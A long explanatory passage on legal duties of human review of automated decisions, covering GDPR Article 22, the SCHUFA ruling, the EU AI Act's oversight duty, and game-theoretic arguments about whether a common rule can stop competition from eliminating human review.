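# Laws that require human review of automated decisions, and whether they can stop a race to full automation

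## What a legal duty of human review is

A legal duty of human review is a rule that forbids an organisation from leaving a certain decision entirely to software. Depending on the rule, a person must make the decision, approve it, review it on request, or at least monitor the system and be able to stop it. Lenders, employers, public offices, doctors and lawyers are subject to such rules in some countries. One argument for these rules is that if competition pushes every firm to let software decide alone, a duty that binds all firms at once may be the only thing that keeps people involved.

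A case from Finland shows what a rule of this kind would change. In July 2015 a man in his thirties from a thinly populated part of the country tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused him. When he asked why, the company first answered that it owed him no reason, and then that it had relied on a score from an outside credit-scoring service. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the man had no payment defaults in the company's records or the credit register, so the scoring system used his sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence. It awarded points according to how common bad credit records were in each group. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. A woman or a Swedish-speaking man with the same record would have received the credit.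 Nobody at the company looked into his income, and the application did not ask for it. This was an automated decision, meaning an outcome for a person or firm that software produces and that takes effect without further human judgement.

If Finnish law had required a person to decide before the company refused anyone credit, a credit officer would have seen the man's clean payment record and a low score based on four facts, none of them about his finances. She could have asked for a payslip and granted the credit if the company had given her time to review the application and let her override the score. If she had been told to follow the score, she would have sent the same refusal under her own name. This would have been token review, in which a person formally approves decisions without the time, information or authority to change them. If the law had instead only let the man ask for a person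 to review the refusal afterward, he would have had to learn that software had made the decision, find out whom to write to, and decide that the building materials were worth the effort.

Discrimination law helped him in the end. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated for more than a year, and in March 2018 a tribunal barred the company from using the method, under threat of a 100,000-euro fine. A human clerk who refused him on the same four facts would have broken the same law. A year later Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman, acting on another customer's complaint about an upper age limit, found that the company's online credit service came under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions, meaning those with legal or similarly significant effects that an organisation takes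 without meaningful human involvement. The EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019) lists orders about the data the company used and the explanations it gave, but none that required it to involve a person in its decisions. A later German case also concerned explanations. A finance company in Hamburg had refused credit cards by algorithm to several applicants with good credit, and the city's data protection commissioner fined it 492,000 euros for failing to explain the refusals properly when the applicants asked, according to the HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025).

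### Four kinds of duty

Laws put a person into the process in four main ways.

| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | When the person acts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on deciding without a human | The firm or public body that decides | Everyone it decides about, whether or not they ask | Before the decision takes effect | GDPR Article 22, in its general rule |
| Right to ask for a human afterwards | The firm or public body that decides | The individual who asks | After the decision, on request | The safeguard that the GDPR attaches to many of the automated decisions it permits |
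| Duty to oversee the system | The system's provider and the organisation using it | The public, through a regulator | While the system runs, when something looks wrong | The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems |
| Personal sign-off | A named, usually licensed, person | The patient, client or court, and the licensing body | Before the decision takes effect | A doctor's signature on a prescription |

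The ban and the right to ask both lead to human review in the strict sense, in which a person examines an individual decision and can change it. They differ in who has to act first. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive told member states to grant people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Bygrave (2000) pointed out in *Minding the machine* that a state could do this in two ways. Norway gave people a right to object, so a firm could go on deciding by machine until somebody did. Belgium prohibited the decisions, with exceptions. Under a prohibition, a lender pays a person to look at every file the rule covers, whereas under a right it pays only for the reviews customers request, which may be very few. According to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note by the law firm Bristows, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the GDPR's version in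 December 2023 as a prohibition in principle that nobody needs to invoke.

A right to ask for review also gives people less than they may expect. On Bygrave's reading of the 1995 text, a firm that received a valid objection had to critically review the criteria behind its decision, but it did not have to change or add to them. Later proposals went further. When the EU was redrafting its consumer credit rules, its data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2021), recommended that consumers be able to obtain a human assessment when a lender assesses their creditworthiness by automated means.

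Human oversight differs from review in that a person monitors a system in operation and can step in, without examining every decision. Under the AI Act, the provider has to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system under its own authority) has to assign someone to do so. The overseer has no duty to look at an individual loan applicant's file. Sign-off is at the other extreme, because the person who approves a decision answers for it personally. A doctor who signs a bad prescription exposes herself to liability and may lose her licence, so she has a reason to resist an employer who wants faster signatures. A bank's review clerk has much less reason to resist, because approving a bad refusal exposes the bank rather than the clerk.

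All four are less definite than a table makes them look. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) observed that European law had embraced such a right and that American law was moving the same way, especially in criminal justice, but that no jurisdiction had defined precisely what the right entails.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers often describe these arrangements by a person's place relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data and produces a result. The terms are loose, but Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define them by cause and effect. A human is in the loop if the process can produce no decision without her contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and she can prevent, change or override them. For example, a loan officer is in the loop if each refusal waits for her approval, and on the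 loop if refusals go out at five o'clock unless she stops one. The two arrangements may feel alike on an ordinary afternoon, but when she is ill, no refusals go out under the first and all of them go out under the second.

A human is out of the loop, in the usual sense, when a decision neither waits for her approval nor can be overridden by her. Baum and Laux's example is a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for anyone to intervene. The same car may wait for the driver's confirmation before it changes lanes, which puts her in the loop, and may choose its own route unless she overrides it, which puts her on the loop. One person can therefore be in, on and out of the loop within a minute, so a firm's claim that it "keeps a human in the loop" is uninformative unless the firm specifies the decision. People can still influence a decision they are out of the loop for, for example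 by setting the car's braking thresholds in advance. Baum and Laux count this as a form of being on the loop, which they call anticipatory, and they expect it to remain workable for AI agents that act too quickly and in too many places for anyone to follow.

Their definitions make three of the four duties easy to classify. A ban on deciding without a human requires a gate, and so does a compulsory sign-off, however routine the signature. The duty to oversee requires a switch. The right to ask for human review afterwards is harder to classify, because the reviewer arrives after the decision has taken effect, like an auditor, but can still reverse that one decision, which an auditor usually does not do.

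Baum and Laux argue against ranking the gate above the switch. A person who must click "approve" on every file but never reads one is a gate that protects nobody, whereas a trained monitor with real power to intervene may protect people better. Their argument about protection is persuasive, though it rests on conceptual analysis, not measurement. But a gate does more than a switch to prevent full autonomy. Under full autonomy, a system decides and acts with no human review of individual decisions. That is compatible with having one attentive person watch a dashboard while the system makes ten thousand decisions a day, and this arrangement may well satisfy a duty to oversee. Of the four duties, only the ban and the sign-off require a person for each decision they cover.

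### Where the duties come from

These laws began with France's data protection law of January 1978, whose final wording is in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977). It forbade courts to base any assessment of a person's conduct on an automated profile, and forbade public bodies and private parties to base one on such a profile alone. It also gave everyone the right to know and contest the data and reasoning that a system used against them. Portugal adopted a similar provision in 1991 and Spain in 1992, but very few countries had one when Article 15 of the 1995 Directive spread the idea across the EU. Article 15 covered only decisions that had a legal or otherwise significant effect on a person and rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate something personal, such as creditworthiness or performance at work. The GDPR, adopted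 in 2016 and in application since May 2018, replaced Article 15 with Article 22. The AI Act of 2024 added a duty to oversee high-risk systems, whether or not a person also takes part in each decision.

The drafters wanted to protect the people affected by automated decisions. The first article of the French law says that computing must serve every citizen and must not harm human identity, human rights, private life or liberty. When the European Commission introduced its first draft of the Directive in 1990, it said the rule protected people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, where powerful institutions might otherwise judge them by their "data shadow". In *The right to a human in the loop*, Jones (2017) traces the theme of human dignity through the same body of law. In 1992 the Commission added a concern that human decision-makers might give a computer's result too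 much weight because it looks objective, and so abdicate their responsibility. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to stop checking it.

The drafters did not set out to slow automation. The clearest sign is the Commission's 1992 position on credit scoring, which let a lender approve an applicant on the score alone. If the score was negative, the lender had to safeguard the applicant's interests, for example by withholding its final answer until it had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. Legislators who feared automation as such would have had no reason to treat approvals and refusals differently. The concern with judgements of character set another limit. Bygrave was confident that Article 15 did not cover a cash machine's refusal to pay out from an empty account, but did cover a refusal that software based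 on the customer's payment history. People now look to these laws to hold back a race to full autonomy. The laws may do so, since rules often have effects beyond their purpose, but that needs an argument.

### The argument for a common floor

A common floor is a minimum duty that binds all competitors, so that none gains by doing less. The argument that human review needs a common floor, and that the law can supply one, has six premises. Some can be true even if others are false, and some may hold for medicine but not for online lending.

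1. Pressure. Review costs wages and time, and a firm that keeps it loses ground to rivals that drop it, even where its managers would rather keep it. If reviewers earn their cost by catching expensive errors, firms will employ them anyway, and the law has nothing to rescue.

2. Remedy. A duty on every rival removes the disadvantage, because all of them bear the cost. This is doubtful where review costs one firm far more than another, or where customers can switch to a substitute outside the duty.

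3. Coverage. The duty reaches the decisions over which firms are racing. Rules about refusing a person a loan or a job leave out most decisions that favour the person, and all those that concern no individual, such as what a company buys or how it changes its own software.

4. Competent reviewers. The person can tell a wrong output from a right one. This depends partly on what she sees. Baum and Laux contrast a radiologist, who reads the scan and knows the patient's history as well as the software's flags, with people whose judgement takes shape through the system itself. A credit officer who knows an applicant only as a score can hardly correct the score.

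5. Real and enforced review. Firms give reviewers enough time and authority to disagree, and regulators find and punish those that do not. Outsiders have trouble telling. A low override rate, the share of machine outputs that human reviewers change or reject, may mean that the machine is good or that nobody is reading.

6. Durability across borders. The duty survives when firms compete with rivals in countries that have none, and when governments compete for those firms. Bygrave already had doubts in 2000, when the EU and the United States agreed terms for sending Europeans' data to America and left the principle of Article 15 out of them. He expected that the EU would probably not require other countries to adopt it either. Inside Europe, the United Kingdom had carried Article 22 over into its own law, but since February 2026 it has permitted most significant automated decisions subject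 to safeguards, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining automated decision-making*.

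## Why competition removes human review, and how a common rule could keep it

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue for the first premise, competitive pressure, across the whole economy. They say people could gradually lose their influence over markets, culture and government, without any AI system seizing power, because firms and states will find AI cheaper or better than people at almost everything. They expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions about investments, suppliers and resources. Companies that kept strict human oversight would then be at a significant disadvantage to those that gave it up, and some might become uncompetitive altogether.

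Two imaginary online lenders each refuse 400 loan applications a day. One lets its software send the refusals. The other has a credit officer spend 20 minutes reviewing each one, which takes about 18 full-time officers. The second lender has to charge higher interest to cover their wages, so customers who compare rates go to its rival. It also answers later, and some applicants take the first offer they get. After a bad year its managers look for savings, and the officers are an easy cost to cut because few customers will notice they are gone.

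Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why the gap should widen. A firm can copy software for the price of computing and run it day and night, while people take years to train. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for staff, but almost nothing comparable for software. Once managers expect software to take over a task, they also have less reason to train people for it, so there may be fewer competent reviewers before the software is ready.

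This argument is a forecast, and it includes no example of a company that lost its market by keeping reviewers. It also concerns strict oversight of a firm's decisions in general, which would cost far more than a duty to review some of them. The pressure on a firm depends on how much review costs relative to what the firm earns on each decision. Twenty minutes of an officer's time hardly matters on a mortgage, but could use up the whole profit on a 200-euro purchase of building materials.

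### Hockey helmets

A firm under this pressure may want to keep its reviewers but dismiss them anyway. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) gives the classic example of such a choice, from ice hockey. After Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a stick, *Newsweek* reported in 1969 that some players went without helmets out of vanity or fear of ridicule, and that many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player called it foolish to go without, but did so "because the other guys don't". He added that everyone would wear a helmet, and nobody would mind, if the league required it. Another player, Don Awrey, announced that he would start wearing one whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that he had not.

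Schelling's definition of a prisoner's dilemma with many players fits firms and review well. Every firm can either review or automate, and each earns more by automating, whatever the others do. But each firm is also better off when more of the others review, and if enough firms review, they earn more than they would if nobody did, even while the rest take advantage of their restraint. If the smallest group that can gain this way is the whole market, only a rule for every firm will work. If it is five large lenders out of thirty, those five could start by themselves, though they would resent the other twenty-five for earning more.

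A compulsory rule can also change how a choice reflects on the people who make it. Schelling pointed out that nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing a batting helmet his league requires, though a voluntary helmet might look cowardly. Similarly, a lender that sends every refusal to an officer when its rivals do not may make investors think it distrusts its own software. Investors would have no reason to infer this if the law required the review.

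According to the Taipei Times (2005), hockey players left to themselves skated without helmets, but almost always favoured compulsory helmets when they voted in secret. A secret vote would also be a good test of whether lenders want compulsory review. A lender that would vote for it while cutting its own reviewers is in the players' position, and a rule would give it something it wants, whereas a lender that would vote against it prefers to automate. Schelling's analysis assumes that everyone faces identical payoffs, which is truer of hockey players than of lenders. A bank that already employs hundreds of credit officers would lose little from a duty to review, and might vote for it because it would burden a start-up with twelve engineers and no officers. Schelling warned that when a group succeeds in disciplining itself, the result need not be good for anyone else, and gave conspirators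 organising a monopoly as an example.

Helmets are also easier to check than review, because a referee can see them. Schelling noted that enforcement usually depends on whether anyone can observe individual choices, and that some choices are easy to conceal. A regulator can check from the office that a person approved a refusal, but it is much harder to find out whether that person read the file.

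### The AI Layoff Trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) analyses a mathematical model in which firms are caught in much the same way, though the harm is lost demand rather than lost review. Each of a number of identical firms in a sector decides what share of its tasks to give to AI. Every automated task eliminates a worker's job. The firm saves the difference between the wage and the price of the AI, although each further task is harder to integrate than the one before. Dismissed workers recover only part of their income elsewhere, so they buy less from the sector. All the firms share the lost sales equally, so the firm that dismissed a worker bears only a fraction of the loss.

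Under the paper's illustrative ratios, a worker earns 100 for a task that AI can do for 30, so automating it saves the firm 70. The dismissed worker recovers 30 of the 100 elsewhere and would have spent half of the missing 70 in the sector, which therefore loses 35 in sales. If the sector has ten firms, the one that automated the task loses 3.5 of those sales, and its rivals lose the other 31.5. Each firm therefore gains from automating any task that costs less than 66.5 to integrate, although the ten firms together would earn most if they automated only tasks that cost less than 35. If integration costs rise evenly from zero for the easiest task to 100 for the hardest, each firm automates about two-thirds of its tasks, when about one-third would be best for all of them.

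The other nine firms' choices do not affect this calculation. If they dismiss many workers, the tenth firm loses sales that keeping its own staff would not recover, and its next dismissal still saves it as much as before. Automating up to 66.5 is therefore a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the others do. Each firm can see the slump coming but still gains nothing by holding back. In the extreme case, where integration costs nothing and each automated task destroys more demand than it saves in wages, every firm automates everything, and all of them earn less than if none had automated.

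More competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would bear the whole loss of demand caused by its automation, so it would automate only as much as suited it, while a firm with a hundred rivals bears only a small share of the loss it causes. Better AI also makes the problem worse. If AI produces more per task than a person, each firm expects to take customers from the others by automating further, but the gains cancel out when they all do so.

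Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think the firms could not simply agree to hold back. If nobody can enforce the agreement, a firm gains by breaking it even if everyone else keeps it. Firms also cannot easily see how much of their rivals' work AI does. The threat of retaliation is weak because automation is hard to reverse, so a firm that has fallen behind cannot undo its rival's lead by automating later. An agreement among only some firms helps a little. If five of the ten firms set their automation together, they take account of half the lost demand and automate less than before, though still more than they would if all ten decided together. The other five automate as much as before.

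They then test six remedies, and only a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss that the task imposes on rivals, corrects the problem completely. In the example with ten firms, the tax would be 31.5 and each firm would stop at 35. A universal basic income, paid to everyone regardless of employment, raises every firm's sales by the same amount however much the firm automates, so it gives no firm a reason to automate less. A tax on profits takes the same share at every level of automation, so the most profitable level does not change. Retraining helps to the extent that dismissed workers find well-paid jobs and keep spending. Giving workers shares in their firm helps, but not enough, because much of the lost demand falls on other firms. Bargaining fails because the firms cannot hold one another to an agreement.

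The paper's abstract states that only such a tax can eliminate the excess, but that is true only among the six remedies the paper compares, which do not include a legal limit on automation. In the model, a limit that every firm obeyed would produce the same result as the tax, because each firm would automate up to the limit and stop. The authors acknowledge that the model covers one sector and a single period, that the effect may so far be too small to detect, and that a tax in one country could push automation abroad.

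In the basic version of the model, a person and an AI system produce identical output. A reviewer would have no errors to find, so the model does not show that human review is worth protecting. A bank could pay the automation tax on every refusal without having a person review any of them. It could also move its credit officers to sales, which would save their jobs but still leave applicants without review.

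As with other kinds of automation, firms themselves will want a common rule on review only if each firm's automation hurts its rivals. Automation that reduces demand does hurt rivals. Removing review might also hurt them if a scandal at one lender made customers distrust all online lenders. But when software wrongly refuses an applicant, most of the harm falls on the applicant and none on rival lenders. If that is the main harm, lenders are more like factories that pollute a river than like hockey players. A government may still have good reasons to require review, but it should expect lenders to oppose the duty and look for ways around it.

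### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how a common rule can work and how it can fail. Two competing lenders each choose whether to have people review their refusals or to automate them. The table gives one lender's yearly profit, which depends on what its rival does.

| | Rival reviews | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Lender reviews | 10 | 5 |
| Lender automates | 13 | 8 |

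If only one lender automates, it can charge less and answer faster, so it takes customers from its rival. It earns 13, and the rival's profit falls to 5. If both automate, neither takes customers from the other. They pass most of the saved wages on to borrowers because they compete on price, and both lose some business because of the software's mistakes, so each earns 8. Whether or not its rival reviews, a lender earns 3 more by automating than by reviewing. Both lenders therefore automate and earn 8 each, although they would earn 10 each if both reviewed.

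Now suppose a law requires both lenders to review, and fines a lender 20 if it is caught without any review. A lender that automates openly gains 3 and risks the fine, so automating is profitable only if the chance of detection in a year is below 15 percent, because 15 percent of 20 is 3. Above that level, if the only alternative to obeying the law were breaking it openly, both lenders would review and earn 10, which they wanted but could not achieve by themselves.

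A lender could also use token review. If this costs 1 a year in wages and is otherwise as profitable as automation, a lender that does it against a rival that genuinely reviews earns 12 before any fine, 2 more than it would earn by reviewing. Token review stops being more profitable than genuine review only when the regulator's chance of detecting it exceeds 10 percent. This threshold is lower than the one for open automation because a lender gains less by pretending to review than by not reviewing. But the lower threshold matters less than the fact that token review is much harder to detect.

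If the regulator detects 20 percent of open automation cases and 5 percent of token review cases, a lender's expected profits after fines are as follows.

| | Rival genuinely reviews | Rival uses token review |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine review | 10 | 5 |
| Token review | 11 | 6 |
| Open automation | 9 | 4 |

Token review is the most profitable choice whatever the rival does, so both lenders choose it. Each earns 6, down from 8 without the law, because it spends 1 on people who approve refusals unread and expects to pay 1 in fines. Applicants get no more review than before, but open automation disappears, so a regulator that looked only at that would conclude that the law had worked.

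The regulator could change this by catching more than 10 percent of token reviewers, or by raising the fine above 40 at the present detection rate. It could also make token review more expensive. Suppose lenders had to record which documents each reviewer opened and for how long, and faking those records raised the cost of token review from 1 to 2.5. Lenders would gain only 0.5 from token review, so they would review genuinely even if the regulator caught only 5 percent of token reviewers.

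These thresholds rise as automation becomes more profitable. If better software doubled the gain from dropping review from 3 to 6, the regulator would have to detect 30 percent of open automation and 25 percent of token review to deter them with the same fine. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that rules requiring human oversight of critical decisions give up some of the value AI could create, and that the incentive to get around them grows with the value given up. For this reason, and because rivals abroad may have no such rules, they expect these rules to serve mostly as stopgaps, though they think the rules may be important steps toward better solutions. In the example, a fine and an inspection rate that are adequate today can become inadequate within a few years, even if no one weakens the law.

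The example measures only the lenders' profits. Borrowers may gain from cheaper loans when both lenders automate, and wrongly refused applicants may lose far more than the 2 that each lender loses. A lender's support for the rule, or opposition to it, is therefore not evidence of whether the rule would benefit the public.

### When review pays for itself

The example depends on automation being more profitable than review. If mistakes that a reviewer would have prevented cost an automating lender more than 3 a year in compensation, bad debts and lost customers, it earns less than it would by reviewing, whether its rival reviews or automates. Both lenders will then keep their reviewers without a law, and a law would only add paperwork.

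Customer trust can produce an intermediate case. Suppose customers avoided a lender that automated alone, so that it earned 9 instead of 13, while the other numbers stayed the same. Each lender would then prefer to review if its rival reviewed and to automate if its rival automated. Economists call this an assurance game. On these numbers, a lender will review if it thinks its rival is more than 75 percent likely to do so. Schelling distinguished cases like this, in which the better outcome lasts without enforcement once everyone expects it, from those that require coercion or an enforceable contract. A published industry standard with credible audits might be enough here, because each lender needs only good reason to believe that the other will comply. But customers can reward review only if they know which lenders do it, and lenders with token reviewers will advertise human review just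 as much as lenders with real ones.

Some companies have brought people back after relying too heavily on software. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Ford had hired 350 veteran engineers over three years to train junior staff and reprogram AI tools that had not worked well. Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said that AI was only as good as the information used to train it. CarExpert's *Ford turns back to veteran engineers after AI falls short on quality*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Ford's quality problems have cost billions of dollars in warranty claims and recalls. It describes the problems as long-running, so AI was probably not their only cause. No law made Ford hire the engineers, but it had a financial reason to do so, because manufacturers have to pay to repair defective cars.

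Amazon's case is similar, but disputed. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which draws on an internal email that the *Financial Times* obtained, Amazon began requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted code changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. An internal briefing had linked a series of outages to changes made with generative AI. Amazon told Fortune (2026) in March that it required no such approval, that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI-written code caused none of them. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes three months of stricter reviews for critical code changes, with more approvals and documentation. According to the article, Amazon lost 120,000 orders in an outage on 2 March and 6.3 million in another three days later. If these figures are roughly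 right, Amazon had good reason to add reviewers whether or not AI caused the outages. It also had a reason to limit the stricter reviews to 90 days, since each additional approval slows its engineers down.

Other firms reversed cuts in jobs that had little to do with reviewing decisions. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia planned to cut 45 customer service jobs after it introduced an AI voice bot, but dropped the plan when the bot could not handle calls properly, according to NDTV's *AI Could Not Replace Humans*. tportal's Croatian report *Povratak otpisanih* adds that calls to the bank increased and that the bank admitted it had not properly assessed how many staff it needed. At IBM, AI answered about 94 percent of employees' routine requests to the human resources department, but the remaining 6 percent, some of them ethically sensitive, needed people. IBM plans to triple its entry-level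 hiring in the United States in 2026. Its head of human resources said that without new recruits the company would have no pipeline of experienced staff in three to five years. IBM has decided to spend money to avoid this loss of skills, which Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to accept.

Surveys suggest that such reversals are common. In a Robert Half survey cited by NDTV, 32 percent of American hiring managers said they had eliminated a job mainly because of AI and later hired someone for the same or a similar role. Robert Half is a staffing firm and profits when companies hire, so its figure deserves some caution. In an Orgvue survey reported by tportal, 39 percent of business leaders had dismissed employees because of AI, and 55 percent of those leaders later admitted that some of the dismissals were mistakes. Neither survey shows how many of the new employees review a machine's decisions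 and how many do the work that the machine did badly.

The reversals also make the news more easily than cuts that succeed. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention that Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer support agents with AI, and that the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. The news site tportal quotes a senior vice president at the payroll company ADP, who said that firms often have to reintroduce human oversight when AI output is inconsistent or wrong, and that this can duplicate work and slow decisions. If so, a firm whose software improved would have good reason to remove the overseers again. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also cite a working paper by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that motivating people to oversee AI effectively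 becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. This is plausible because a reviewer who finds one error in a thousand files has little reason to read the next one carefully.

Competition does not always remove human review. Ford, Amazon and the Commonwealth Bank all brought people back, or considered it, because errors led to warranty claims, lost orders or angry callers. But companies often get no such feedback on decisions about individuals, especially refusals.

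Another illustrative lender pays 15 for each file that an officer reviews. Among 20 approved loans of 2,000 each, one goes to a borrower who will never repay. Having an officer check all 20 costs 300 and saves nearly 2,000 if she spots the bad loan, so the lender will pay for the review. Among 20 refused applicants, one would have repaid in full and earned the lender 100. Checking those 20 files also costs 300 but recovers 100 at most, so the lender loses money on the review. It will probably never discover that it refused a good applicant, because it cannot observe whether she would have repaid.

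The refused applicant may lose much more than 100, for example if she has to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, but that loss does not appear in the lender's accounts. The lender therefore has a commercial reason to check its approvals and no comparable reason to check its refusals. A legal duty to review refusals would give it one. But because the lender gains little from doing the review well, this is the kind of duty it is most tempted to meet with token review.

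## GDPR Article 22 and the meaning of "solely"

In the European Union, Article 22 of the GDPR imposes a duty of this kind on lenders and most other organisations that make decisions about people. Its main rule gives a person the right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing", and most disputes are about the word "solely". If a person takes a meaningful part in the decision, Article 22 does not apply, and on the usual reading neither do the GDPR's special duties to explain solely automated decisions. A lender can therefore comply by paying officers to review refusals properly, or by meeting the conditions for refusing people automatically. It may also break the rule by employing token reviewers and hoping to avoid detection.

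### What the rule covers

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, more than five years after the GDPR came into application (Verfassungsblog, 2023). In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, the court explained that the Article applies only when there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. If any of these conditions is missing, Article 22 does not restrict the firm's use of automation, but the rest of the GDPR still applies.

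The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges interpreted the word broadly. It can include an intermediate step, such as calculating how likely someone is to repay a loan, if that step has serious consequences for them.

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or status, for example by refusing them a housing benefit or cancelling their contract. A similarly significant effect is harder to define. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention. The national data protection authorities added access to health services and university places in joint guidelines. They thought that most targeted advertising falls below the threshold, but that repeatedly advertising high-interest loans to someone the firm knows is in financial trouble could exceed it.

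Under the standard test for "solely", which comes from the same guidelines, human involvement counts only if it is meaningful. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and she must consider all the relevant data. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a paper about applying this test, repeats the authorities' warning that a firm cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". According to Rijo, the authorities adopted the guidelines in October 2017 and revised them in February 2018, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings the authorities together, endorsed them that May.

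A clerk who needs her manager's permission to depart from the score lacks authority, and a temporary worker who cannot read a credit report lacks competence. An officer with both authority and competence still fails the test if she sees only the applicant's name and a recommendation. The authorities' example of fabricated human involvement is a person who routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any real influence on the result.

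The authorities set no minimum time per file or minimum override rate, so a firm cannot know in advance how much review is enough. But they told firms to record, in the risk assessment that the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of personal data, how far people take part in decisions and at what stage. An inspector can compare that record with what staff actually do, though a firm that plans to use token reviewers will presumably describe them as real ones.

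### A prohibition or a right to object

The word "right" in Article 22 could mean only a right to object, like the one Norway granted. The United Kingdom's Data Protection Act 1998 granted the same kind of right. The law firm Allen & Overy explains that the Act let people send a company written notice not to make decisions about them by automated means.

The authorities rejected this reading of the GDPR in their guidelines, and the CJEU did the same in SCHUFA. The best argument for a prohibition is that the Article lists the cases in which a firm may decide automatically, such as when the person has explicitly consented. If firms could decide automatically until somebody objected, the list would have little purpose, and the consent exception would make little sense, since a person who had objected would hardly have consented. The argument for the other reading relies on the word "right" and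 on convenience, since many borrowers would prefer an instant answer from software to waiting a week for a considered one. Rijo notes that the European Commission has since tried to change the authorities' reading.

The difference is large for the lender with 400 refusals a day and 18 officers. If one refused applicant in a hundred asks for human review, then under a right to object the lender has to review only four files a day, which takes 80 minutes. It can dismiss almost all its officers, and its costs will be close to those of a rival with no reviewers. Therefore only a prohibition can hold all lenders to a common minimum of human review, and it can't do so if most of them can use an exception.

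### The exceptions

A firm may make a solely automated decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

The authorities interpret necessity narrowly. A firm cannot claim that automation is necessary if a less intrusive method would achieve the same goal effectively, and speed, consistency and fewer bad debts are not enough by themselves to make the processing necessary for a contract. On this view, a lender cannot rely on the exception merely because a rival without officers has lower costs. But the authorities also accept in their guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to produce a shortlist. By the same reasoning, a lender that refuses 40,000 people a day, and would need about 1,800 officers, has a better claim to the exception than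 one that refuses 400. If automation lets one lender take customers from the others, its growth strengthens its legal case for automating.

National laws can authorise automated decisions too, and the preamble gives the detection of fraud and tax evasion as examples. The commentary on Mondaq, a legal analysis website, lists the permissibility of automated decisions among the matters on which national law can lead to different outcomes within the EU. The minimum protection therefore varies between member states, but SCHUFA limits how far. The CJEU held that a national law must protect the people concerned, at least by letting them obtain human intervention, and cannot authorise profiling that breaks the GDPR's general principles.

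Explicit consent is the easiest exception for an online lender to use, because the lender can add a consent box to its application form. The authorities warn that consent is not always an appropriate basis and that the firm must show that people understood what they agreed to. But an applicant who needs the money urgently has little reason to refuse.

When a firm relies on a contract or on consent, the third paragraph of Article 22 requires it to give the person at least human intervention, a chance to express their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the decision, and must thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the applicant adds. But the reviewer acts only on request, so the exceptions turn the prohibition back into a right that people must invoke. A lender with valid consent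 from all its applicants needs a part-time reviewer instead of 18 officers, just as it would if Article 22 were not a prohibition.

The rule is stricter for sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation. The firm needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, and in both cases it must protect the person's rights and interests. It cannot rely on the decision being necessary for a contract. A life insurer that lets software refuse people on the basis of their medical records would therefore normally need their explicit consent. The authorities also pointed out that firms can create sensitive data by inference, for example by estimating someone's health from their food shopping. A lender that feeds shopping records into its model might come under the stricter rule even if it never asks about health.

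### SCHUFA and the score behind the decision

SCHUFA is a private company that supplies German lenders with credit scores. It places a person in a group of people with similar characteristics and predicts that she will behave as they did. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

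The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which saw a gap in the law. If the law treated only the lender as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

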